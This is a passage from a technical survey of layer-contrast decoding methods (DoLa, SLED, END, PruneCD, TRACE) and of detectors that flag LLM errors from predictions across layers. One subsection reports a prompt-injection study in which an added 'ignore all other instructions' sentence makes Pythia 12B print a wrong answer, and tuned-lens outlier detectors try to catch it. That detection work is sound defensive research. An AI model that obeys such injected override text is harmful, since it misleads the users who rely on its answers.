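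Such a pattern is likely on TruthfulQA because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which a model learns from text just as it learns facts. Nothing in this process would make the model retrieve "August 2, 1776" as the signing date of the Declaration of Independence in its later layers but "July 4, 1776" in its earlier ones.

The logit lens reads early layers poorly, so the model may distinguish the answers earlier than these curves suggest. This doesn't help DoLa, because DoLa divides by the output of the same lens. If that output doesn't separate the answers at layer 10, dividing by it can't separate them either.

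*PruneCD* (2025) reports that the layer DoLa selects can be uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa often chose the earliest layer available. The early distributions had an average entropy of 11.75 nats, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The maximum for that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76 nats, so the early distributions were almost flat. Dividing by a flat distribution leaves the order of the plausible tokens unchanged. If DoLa also applies the softmax and uses no cutoff, it gives the same probabilities as the ordinary model, which would explain why the two sets of scores for Llama 3 8B are nearly identical.

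Da Silva and colleagues could not establish why the first Llama generation behaves differently. They suspected a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, which many newer models undergo. But in OLMo, a model with public training checkpoints, the probabilities of right and wrong answers already rose together across layers after 100 billion training tokens, long before that stage. Architectural differences, such as the number of layers or the type of attention, showed no clear relation to DoLa's success. Other possible causes are the amount and quality of the training text.

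### Later use of DoLa

The DoLa team does not seem to have published a reply to the replication. Chuang's code page for DoLa lists only the first Llama generation as supported and does not discuss the missing softmax. Hugging Face's *dola* page still offers the method as a community add-on to a widely used software library. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still explains DoLa by the original premise that factual knowledge is located in particular layers.

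In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tested DoLa on newer models as a baseline for their own method. They report that DoLa raised MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3% in Mistral-7B and from 47.5% to 57.7% in Gemma-7B. Da Silva and colleagues had found a gain of only 0.03 points for the same Mistral model.

The conflict may come from differences in scoring. Sakai and colleagues state that they followed the original evaluation protocol. For TruthfulQA, that would mean no softmax, but their formula for DoLa includes one. Their MC2 for LLaMA-7B, 56.5%, lies between the two values that Chuang and colleagues report, so it does not show which scoring they used. Sakai and colleagues do not cite the replication.

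Their FACTOR results are better evidence for DoLa. On the Wikipedia passages, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test, DoLa raised accuracy from 60.6% to 64.6% in Mistral and from 60.5% to 63.3% in Gemma. On the news passages, DoLa did not improve Mistral's accuracy in either study. In LLaMA-65B, the largest Llama model, DoLa lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia passages from 72.1% to 70.4%, whereas the original study had found a slight gain.

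Sakai and colleagues also recorded which layers DoLa selects in LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, it selected layer 16, the earliest permitted layer, more than 80% of the time. The choice of layer adapts to individual tokens much less than the method's description suggests.

In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators warn that a flaw in the old multiple-choice versions could inflate scores, and they recommend a new version. The models they compared scored about the same on the old and new versions, so they think past results are probably valid. That comparison does not address the length bias, which comes from how researchers score the answers.

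### Do late layers add facts or remove them?

DoLa amplifies the changes made by late layers, on the assumption that these layers add correct information. The research on overthinking found cases where late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one, and stopping at an earlier layer discards those changes. The two methods make opposite corrections, and the final distribution alone does not show which is appropriate.

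If the final layer always gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.50 and the right answer 0.40, the effect of each method depends on the probabilities in the early layers.

| | Early probability, right answer | Early probability, wrong answer | Stopping early | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers add the right answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | wrong | right (0.80) |
| Late layers add the wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | right | wrong (0.83) |
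| Both answers rise by the same factor | 0.008 | 0.010 | unclear | tie |
| The early layer is flat | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | unclear | wrong (0.56) |

The first case requires a wrong answer that is easy to guess from a little context and a right one that takes more layers to retrieve. This could happen when a common word fits the sentence but the correct answer is a rare name. Gupta and colleagues found that later layers often replace common words with rarer ones. But the rarer word can be wrong, and DoLa would also amplify a false name whose probability rises in the later layers.

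The second case can occur when the prompt contains false information that the model copies in its later layers. In GPT-J, false examples lower accuracy mainly through attention heads in those layers. On such prompts, DoLa should make the error worse, because the false label is the token whose probability has grown the most. Running DoLa on Halawi and colleagues' prompts would test this.

Both premises can hold in the same model. Pythia 6.9B gained from DoLa on TruthfulQA, and with false examples it did better on 11 of 16 tasks when stopped early, though that result is weak on its own. Llama 2 7B gained almost nothing from DoLa but did better on all 16 tasks when stopped early. The DoLa and early-stopping tests used different prompts as well as different methods, so these results do not show that late layers generally help one model and harm the other.

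In some errors, no layer seems to contain the right answer. Huang and colleagues studied factual questions for which models gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.95. In Mistral-7B, the right token ranked below 50th in more than a third of these cases, and probes trained on the intermediate states detected no sign that the model had retained it. Neither stopping early nor contrasting layers can recover an answer that is missing from both the earlier and final layers' distributions.

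They also tried DoLa on 4,422 questions with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. It reduced these confident errors from 324 to 297 (8.3%) and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If the model had answered about half of the questions correctly, the 2.9% loss would be about 64 correct answers, more than twice the number of confident errors removed. Some of those 27 answers may also still be wrong, because the count excludes errors with a probability below 0.95.

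## Later methods that correct the output with evidence from earlier layers

DoLa contrasts the final prediction with that of one early layer, which it selects by how much the two distributions differ. It relies on the assumption that the later prediction is more factual, which one subsequent method drops. Other methods use all the layers, replace the early layer with a more informative comparison, or select it differently.

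### Using every layer

*SLED* (2024), short for Self Logits Evolution Decoding, treats the correction as one small training step on the final logits. It first estimates a distribution $q$, meant to represent knowledge that the model has but its output underexpresses. For each earlier layer, the method looks at how the logits change between that layer and the last. If the change resembles what training would do if a given token were the right answer, that token gets a larger share of $q$. SLED then moves the logits $z$ of the leading tokens towards $q$:

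$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \alpha\,(p_i - q_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's final probability and $\alpha$ is the step size. The difference $p_i - q_i$ is the gradient of the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$, so the step reduces that divergence.

*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of British Columbia. The answer is Victoria, but Vancouver is better known. Suppose the final layer gives Vancouver 0.60 and Victoria 0.40, while $q$ gives them 0.30 and 0.70. With $\alpha = 2$, Vancouver's logit falls by 0.6 and Victoria's rises by 0.6, so Victoria's probability becomes 0.69. No logit can move by more than $\alpha$, because $p_i$ and $q_i$ both lie between 0 and 1, so SLED cannot overturn a lead of more than $2\alpha$, which is 4 logits here.

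Rashtchian and Juan, who helped to develop SLED at Google, describe $q$ more simply, as a weighted average of the distributions from all layers. An average would favor tokens that were probable in earlier layers, whereas the estimate in the paper mainly favors tokens whose logits have risen since then, as DoLa does. Rashtchian and Juan's second example fits the average better. In it, a shop sells six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount, and the model leaves out the discount because it writes "=" after "6 x 10". Many intermediate layers predict another "x" there, and with SLED the model writes "x" instead.

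*SLED* reports accuracy improvements of up to 20% in tests that covered multiple-choice questions, open-ended answers and step-by-step reasoning. In later tests on Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral models, Rashtchian and Juan report gains of up to 16% on two datasets over both ordinary decoding and DoLa. They also report that generation was about 4% slower than with DoLa.

Cross-layer entropy decoding, or END, scores each candidate token by how its own probability changes over a range of layers. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, noticed that in Llama-2-7B, the probabilities of names tend to shoot up in the higher layers, while those of other tokens grow gently. They argue that no single early layer suits every candidate, because different tokens rise at different depths. For each token $v$, they divide its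 probability at each layer by the sum over the chosen layers, and calculate the entropy of the result:

$$q_\ell(v) = \frac{p_\ell(v)}{\sum_k p_k(v)}, \qquad E(v) = -\sum_\ell q_\ell(v) \ln q_\ell(v), \qquad \hat p(v) \propto e^{-\lambda E(v)}\, p_L(v).$$

(The paper's formula for $E$ omits the minus sign, but the text makes clear that one is intended.) Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. It gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 at three successive layers, while Olympia's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.08 to 0.40. Seattle's entropy is 1.10 and Olympia's is 0.60. With $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted scores are 0.17 for Seattle and 0.22 for Olympia, so the model correctly answers Olympia. The entropy ignores the order of the layers, so a token whose probability fell from 0.40 to 0.08 to 0.02 would get the same adjustment as Olympia. This rarely matters, because that token's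 final probability would be low.

On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, END raised Llama-2-7B-chat's MC1 score from 33.5% to 34.4%, while DoLa raised it to 33.7%. The other models tested (larger Llama 2 models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B) gained even less. Gains were much larger when the models wrote their own answers. END raised the share of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers that were both truthful and informative from 39.4% to 61.2%, while DoLa raised it to 49.0%. On TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer to a factual question, END raised accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9%, and DoLa raised it to 45.2%.

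Two other methods extrapolate the trend across layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits over successive layers and uses it to adjust the output. It reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the probabilities of important tokens beyond the last layer, then contrasts them with those from a lower layer. Both methods should go wrong when a false answer is rising across layers, as with GPT-J's copied labels.

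### A more informative comparison

DoLa's early layer often has an almost flat distribution, and dividing by it changes little. *PruneCD* therefore compares the full model with a copy that skips a few layers but still runs the last ones. As pruning experiments have shown, a model can lose some middle layers and still make sensible predictions. The score of a token is

$$\ln p_{\text{full}}(v) - \lambda \ln p_{\text{pruned}}(v).$$

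On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the pruned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 2.27 nats, not far above the full model's 1.37. On average, 15.5 of its 25 most likely tokens were also among the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layer.

To decide which layers to skip, the researchers removed one layer at a time and measured the MC1 score on a validation set from TruthfulQA. They then skipped the layers whose removal had lowered the score the most. This selection requires labelled questions but is done only once per model. The full and pruned models can then run in one batch. Generation was 6% slower than ordinary decoding, compared with 14% slower for DoLa.

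PruneCD raised MC1 from 38.6% to 42.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where DoLa gained only 0.1 points. In Llama 3.2 models with 3 and 1 billion parameters, PruneCD gained 5.1 and 0.8 points. The search for layers used the same kind of question, so these scores probably overstate the benefit. GSM8K is a better test of whether the benefit carries over. On it, PruneCD gained 3 to 5 points in all three models, while DoLa gained at most 1. On TriviaQA, PruneCD gained 0.5 to 1.1 points.

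*LayerCake* (2025) suppresses attention to punctuation in early layers and to words that carry concepts in intermediate layers, because these are the tokens that each group of layers relies on most. This makes the model less factual, and the method then contrasts the ordinary prediction with the degraded one. Like PruneCD, it gets the weaker prediction by damaging the computation rather than stopping it early.

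### Choosing the early layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's contrast and change only how the layer is chosen, comparing layers by their attention instead of their predictions. For each layer, they average the attention weights of all heads, which gives a distribution over earlier positions in the text. One of their three rules selects the layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Another selects the layer with the most spread-out attention, and the third selects the layer with the most concentrated attention.

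The largest improvement was in LLaMA-7B, where selecting the most concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8%, although MC1 fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. In the other five models, the best of the three rules beat DoLa's MC2 by 0.1 to 2.5 points. DoLa had the highest MC1 in four of the six models. Gains of a few tenths of a point on 817 questions could easily be due to chance, especially since they come from the best of three rules. Like DoLa, the rule based on divergence tends to select the earliest layer allowed, so the two often make the same comparison.

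On FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, Sakai and colleagues' best rule raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from DoLa's 62.1% to 62.6% and Gemma-7B's from 63.3% to 64.1%. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so the study does not show whether choosing layers by attention makes written answers more factual.

### TRACE: a different correction for each case

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that neither early nor late layers are generally more truthful. For each question, TRACE therefore selects the final layer, an intermediate layer or the first reading. It works only when the possible answers are listed in advance. It applies the logit lens at every layer and scores each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, which avoids the bias towards long answers in DoLa's original scoring.

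TRACE begins by asking whether the layers disagree in more than one way. It takes the scores from the second half of the network, subtracts each layer's mean, and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the matrix that describes how the candidates' scores vary together. The effective dimension is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if the differences between candidates follow one fixed pattern that only grows, shrinks or reverses from layer to layer. With two candidates it is always 1, because there is only one difference.

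If $d$ is above 1.0015, TRACE looks for the layer that most clearly favours one token. Otherwise its choice depends on a ratio $I$, which it calculates from the model's weights without running the model. The ratio is supposed to show whether the late layers strengthen earlier evidence ($I > 1$) or move away from it.

| Case | When TRACE intervenes | Answer it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $d > 1.0015$ | An intermediate layer's favourite has a much larger lead, and the final layer is uncertain | The favourite of the layer with the largest lead relative to its entropy |
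| $d \le 1.0015$ and $I > 1$ | A score $t$, which mixes in earlier layers, separates the top two answers more than the final score $b$ | The best answer under $t$, or under $2b - t$ if $t$ lowers the score of the final favourite |
| $d \le 1.0015$ and $I \le 1$ | The final layer gives even its favourite a probability below 0.37 per token | The best answer at layer 0 |

In all other situations, TRACE keeps the final layer's answer.

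Ranade tested TRACE on 15 models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-1B to GPT-OSS-120B. The tests used TruthfulQA and two datasets from HaluEval, in which a model has to prefer a correct answer or summary to a hallucinated one. With the same settings throughout, TRACE raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first by an average of 12.3 percentage points, with gains in all 45 combinations of model and dataset. It took 2.3 times as long as ordinary scoring. Ranade reports no comparison with DoLa or SLED and no tests on open-ended answers.

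TRACE's average gain was 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on HaluEval's questions and 17.0 on its summaries. On the summaries, 13 of the 15 models began below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so something in the scoring must favour the hallucinated summaries. For nine models, reversing every original answer would have given a higher score than TRACE. Qwen3-14B, for example, rose from 24.2% to 32.0% with TRACE, but would have reached 75.8% with its original answers reversed.

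TRACE's rule can itself reverse an answer that earlier layers support. Suppose the final scores $b$ are −1.0 for answer A and −1.2 for answer B, and the mixed scores $t$ are −1.5 and −2.5. Both sets of scores favour A. But the mixed scores separate the answers more and are lower for A, so TRACE uses $2b - t$, which gives −0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and it chooses B. Where a model is usually wrong, such reversals will often help, but they are not evidence that an earlier layer encoded the correct answer.

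The return to layer 0 is even harder to explain as recovered knowledge. Layer 0 comes before any attention, so an answer's score there depends almost entirely on which word follows which in the answer, not on the question. Yet this step accounts for about 6 of the 8.5 points gained by the six models that use it. The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers in these datasets differ in wording.

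The TruthfulQA gains come almost entirely from the branch that searches for the clearest layer, and they are better evidence that intermediate readings are useful. One question is about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake, and the true answer is that zodiac signs are not correlated with personality. All 15 models ranked a stereotype first at the final layer, and TRACE corrected 12 of them. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the decisive layer was the third of 80, where the logit lens recovers very little information about the next token. The correction there may also depend more on the wording of the true answer than on information stored in the model.

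### Written answers and outside tests

The evidence for the attention-guided rules and TRACE comes entirely from multiple-choice scoring. END and PruneCD have their largest gains on written answers to TruthfulQA. The table shows the percentage of these answers judged both truthful and informative. The first row comes from Wu and colleagues and the others from *PruneCD*.

| | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | END | PruneCD |
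|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 39.4 | 49.0 | 61.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.3 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.9 | 53.4 | 35.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 37.6 | 51.2 | 44.1 | 58.1 |

Fewer refusals explain part of these gains, as they did in the original DoLa results. END reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals from 20.3% of the questions to 5.5%. The truthful share of the answers it did give also rose, from about 48% to 65%, so the gain didn't come only from refusing less. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, PruneCD lowered truthfulness from 73.4% to 66.5%, and the combined score rose only because many more answers were informative.

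None of these methods improved accuracy by more than 2.5 points on TriviaQA, where each question has a definite right answer. They seem to have much more effect on how models respond to questions that invite a misconception or a refusal than on how many facts models recall.

END is one of two methods here that another team has retested, and most of its advantage disappeared. In the *PruneCD* tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, END gained 4 points on written TruthfulQA answers and 0.1 on TriviaQA. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4 points. The retest is not an exact replication because it used different models from Wu and colleagues, and the team that ran it has a competing method.

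SLED has fared better. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) adapted it to newer models with help from the original team and got LLaMA-2 results consistent with the original ones. The researchers chose SLED's settings on GSM8K, so its GSM8K scores may be somewhat too high. In one of their examples, which SLED did not fix, the model was asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. It wrote that the games are for athletes with disabilities but still answered no. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) also uses SLED and DoLa to study how decoding affects estimates of a model's uncertainty.

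Even the effect of DoLa, the baseline, varies between studies. It raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 15 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Ranade cites a result from He and colleagues in which it lowered Mistral-7B's score from 53.8% to 42.9%. A gain over DoLa is therefore hard to interpret without the score for ordinary decoding.

### Confident errors after post-training

Huang and colleagues doubt that any correction at the output can fix the most important errors, wrong answers given with near certainty. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting an answer as confident if the geometric mean probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35, from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B.

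Confident right answers also became more common, so the errors' share of all confident answers grew by less. It still rose from 2.6% to 25.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 2.6% to 10.7% in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is a serious loss of reliability. The chat format explains only part of this loss, because the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models even on questions without it. In a series of public checkpoints built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, confident errors rose at every stage, from 0.3% of all questions in the base model to 1.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8% after preference training and 3.8% after reinforcement learning.

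Huang and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the last 15% of layers, where the top token's lead over the second grew from near zero to more than 4 logits in Mistral-7B. But confident right answers showed the same growth, which is expected because the researchers selected both groups for high final confidence. A method that rewards late growth would therefore strengthen wrong answers along with right ones.

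The researchers tested layer contrast directly by trying 24 settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. Among the settings that met their requirement of preserving at least 97% of the right answers, the best had a net gain of only two to four answers. One of these corrected four of Qwen3-8B's errors and lost no right answers. Of the settings that failed the requirement, one for Mistral-7B corrected 22 errors but spoiled 16 right answers, and one for Qwen spoiled 198.

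These settings subtract a fixed fraction of one chosen layer's logits. They do not choose a new layer for each token, as DoLa does, and the study did not test SLED, END or PruneCD. In a larger comparison, Huang and colleagues also reran ordinary decoding as a control. The table shows the net gain, the number of confident errors removed minus the number of right answers lost.

| | Ordinary decoding, rerun | Layer contrast |
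|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +21 | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3 | −83 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +17 | +14 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | −3 | +2 |

Ordinary decoding should show no gain over itself, so a gain of 21 shows how much the result can change for reasons unrelated to layers, such as a different prompt. Compared with this control, layer contrast does not clearly help any of the four models, and it makes Qwen's results much worse.

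Confident errors are an unusually hard test for these methods, partly because the methods limit which corrections they can make. DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, so it cannot change the choice once the top token has more than 0.91. SLED is limited too, because its steps are bounded. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied, the wrong token led the right one by about 10 logits on average, so SLED would need a step size of at least 5 to reverse a typical case. The results are therefore weak evidence about errors made with moderate confidence, where a small correction could change the answer.

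The right token's rank also varies by dataset. On TriviaQA, whose questions mostly concern well-known facts, the right token was among the top five in about half of the confident errors. On PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, its median rank was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen.

Huang and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Their version of preference training stops rewarding the model for widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers once that gap reaches a limit, which is lower where the original model was uncertain. In Mistral-7B, this produced 2.4% fewer confident errors than ordinary preference training after one pass over the data, and 35% fewer after eight passes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing damage from prolonged training.

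## Detecting errors from the path of a prediction across layers

An error detector estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, so that someone can check it. Unlike a method that corrects the output, it doesn't have to find a better answer. The simplest detector uses the final layer's confidence. Some researchers instead use the prediction's whole path across the layers. They hypothesize that two answers can reach the same final confidence by different paths, and that the path helps show which answer is wrong.

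Suppose a 32-layer model answers two questions, and a lens gives its answers these probabilities.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A detector that uses only the last layer cannot distinguish the two answers. But the probability of A jumps in the middle of the network, as if the model had retrieved a fact there, while B starts as a weak guess and gains most of its probability at the end. If answers like B are wrong more often than answers like A, the trajectory contains information about errors that the final confidence lacks.

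Most studies score detectors by their AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, if a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and 5% of all answers are wrong, about five in six of its alarms are false.

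### Right and wrong recall of the same fact

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of trajectory on facts that Llama-2-7B-chat could recall. They wrote several prompts for each fact and looked for facts that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

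When the model was right, the tuned lens assigned its answer almost no probability in the early layers, then the probability rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. When the model was wrong, the token it eventually produced was usually visible before layer 20, and its probability did not rise as steeply. The logit lens showed these wrong tokens only in the last two layers.

Even at the layer where it did best, the right answer ranked first in only 31% of the failed cases, compared with 78% of the successful ones. Most of these errors therefore look like failures to retrieve the fact, and only some look like overthinking, in which later layers override a right answer.

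Jiang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the probability of the answer's first token at every layer. Using the curves from both lenses, it identified wrong answers with 82–88% accuracy in four models. That figure is hard to interpret because accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. If 80% were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would be 80% accurate. Jiang and colleagues also report no result for a classifier that uses only the final layer's probability, so their results do not show that the earlier layers helped.

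The type of error may explain part of the difference in trajectories. When the researchers sorted about 200 errors by hand, only about half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were irrelevant or, like the answer about Barrow, uncertain. Such answers often begin with a common word like "not", and the tuned lens tends to favour common words in early layers regardless of the text. Repeating the comparison with only the errors that name a person, place or thing would show whether wrong answers do appear earlier.

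### Detecting injected instructions

A detector can also learn what normal trajectories look like and flag unusual ones, which requires no examples of errors. Belrose and colleagues tried this on prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source contains instructions for the model. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without an added sentence telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

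For each prompt, the researchers recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer under the tuned lens. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to data from normal prompts only. The first, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and measures how few splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. The second, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. As a baseline, the researchers measured how far the raw state at the middle layer was from its usual range. The table gives the AUROC on six of the tasks, using the better of the two outlier detectors for each lens.

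| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO (duration and timing of events) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the other three tasks, the tuned lens and the baseline were both perfect. The trajectory beat the single-layer baseline on only one of the nine tasks and did clearly worse on two. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the baseline uses a detailed description of one layer, while the trajectory uses a brief description of every layer.

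Attacks were easiest to detect on the datasets where they most reduced the model's accuracy. Accuracy fell from 67% to zero on BoolQ, but only from 96% to 63% on SciQ. A failed attack should barely change the trajectory of the model's answer, so some of the missed attacks are harmless. False alarms could be a larger problem. The test included only ordinary and injected prompts, so it does not show whether the detectors would also flag unusual but harmless ones.

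### TriLens: entropy at three points in every layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that applies the logit lens at three points in each layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. It keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution, so a model with $L$ layers yields $3L$ numbers, or 96 for Llama-3-8B. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, turns these numbers into a risk score.

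Reading the attention and MLP outputs separately can reveal a conflict that is not visible in the residual stream. Suppose the attention block strongly favours "Olympia" and the MLP block strongly favours "Seattle". Both readings have low entropy, but the prediction from their sum may be split between the two cities. However, the separate readings are not themselves predictions of the model, and normalizing each output separately removes information about how much it contributes to the sum.

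Yang and colleagues tested three models on 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. HaluEval, SQuAD2 and HotpotQA supply a text to answer from, while TriviaQA relies on the model's memory. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
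| Perplexity | Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.53–0.75 |
| Length-normalized entropy | Average entropy of the output | 0.59–0.74 |
| SAPLMA | Raw activations | 0.70–0.83 |
| ICR Probe | How each layer updates the residual stream | 0.74–0.84 |
| TriLens | Entropy at three points per layer | 0.81–0.94 |

TriLens had the highest score in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.83 and TriLens 0.81. TriLens also transferred fairly well between datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.91 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.85 on a different one. ICR Probe's average fell from 0.83 to 0.74, and SAPLMA's from 0.78 to 0.68.

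A major limitation of these results is that the models did not write the answers. The researchers gave each model a question with a ready-made answer and recorded the entropies as the model read it. A model can assign low probability to a wrong answer it would never have given, and detecting that low probability is easier than detecting the model's own mistakes.

Right and wrong answers in such datasets may also differ in wording, which was the most likely explanation for some of TRACE's gains on HaluEval. The TriLens results may have the same problem. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the most informative single layer was layer 1 for HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.70, and layer 2 for SQuAD2, with 0.75. The logit lens recovers very little about the next token that early, so these readings probably reflect the words of the answer more than any judgement about it. If the datasets share these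 differences in wording, that would also help the detector transfer between them.

### LLM Microscope: the model's own answers

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on TriviaQA and MMLU, using answers that the models had written themselves. At each layer and token position, the researchers recorded the entropy under the logit lens, the rank and log-probability of the token that the model eventually chose, and whether that token was among the few most likely. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted whether the answer was right.

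Detecting errors from the trajectory gave an AUROC of 0.75–0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71–0.94 on MMLU. As a baseline, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, which gave 0.51–0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.50–0.63 on MMLU. The gap was small for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, where the trajectory reached 0.79 and the stated confidence 0.78. The tuned lens, available for three of the models, did no better than the logit lens.

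Liu and colleagues also measured how much each MLP block changes the prediction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the logit-lens distributions before and after the block. They used this divergence to estimate how much the model draws on stored knowledge. By itself, the divergence predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.72–0.77 on TriviaQA, but it was barely better than chance on MMLU.

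The same measure forms part of a test of whether a model has received good context. For each TriviaQA question, the researchers prepared a passage with the right answer, a version in which a language model had replaced that answer with a false one, and a passage about something else. They scored a context $C$ for question $Q$ as

$$\Psi(Q, C) = \mathrm{ECS}(Q,C) - \lambda\, \mathrm{PKS}(Q,C).$$

ECS is the similarity between the final states of the answer's tokens and those of the context tokens that receive the most attention. PKS is the average change that the MLP blocks make, and $\lambda$ puts the two on the same scale. A high score should mean that the model relies more on the context than on its memory.

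On average across four models, the correct passage scored higher than the false one for 79% of questions and higher than the irrelevant one for 84%. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct passage than with the false one only about 20% of the time. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as failures and models often repeat the same rating. The internal score is more sensitive, but the test compares two passages for the same question. A user usually has just one passage and would need to know what score is too low.

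### Wrong answers that take over early

Some detectors look for a late change of direction in the prediction. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) compares each layer's change to the next-token distribution with the previous layer's change. If the two changes point in sufficiently opposite directions, the method treats the layer as a source of hallucination. This suits errors caused by overthinking, but it would miss a wrong answer that leads from an early layer and only gains probability after that.

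Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, found many errors of that kind in Qwen3-Omni, a 48-layer model that accepts sound. They asked it questions about audio clips twice, once with the clip and once with only the model's own written caption. Given a recording of a roar, the model correctly answered "lion", but given only the caption, it answered "wolf".

The researchers applied the logit lens to 73 clips that the model got right when given the sound but wrong when given the caption. In the caption runs, the wrong concept first became dominant at a median of 12% of the model's depth, around layer 6, and the model typically never revised it. The wrong concept had become dominant by 20% of the depth in 59% of cases, and before the output layer in 85%.

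A detector that flags late reversals would miss most of these errors. It could also flag correct answers, since later layers routinely replace the common words that rank highest in early layers.

An early start is not a reliable sign of error either. In the same audio model, information from the sound begins to favour the right answer at about 12% of the depth, roughly where the wrong concepts take over in the caption runs. A detector would need something besides the starting layer to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as how steeply the probability rises or how uncertain the model remains.

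The audio study is limited evidence about errors in general. The captions omitted the detail that decided the answer, so the model was unlikely to reach the right answer at one layer and replace it at a later one. The logit lens is also unreliable at such early layers, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. They found the pattern in one model and only on clips selected because the caption misled it.

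### Does the path add anything to final confidence?

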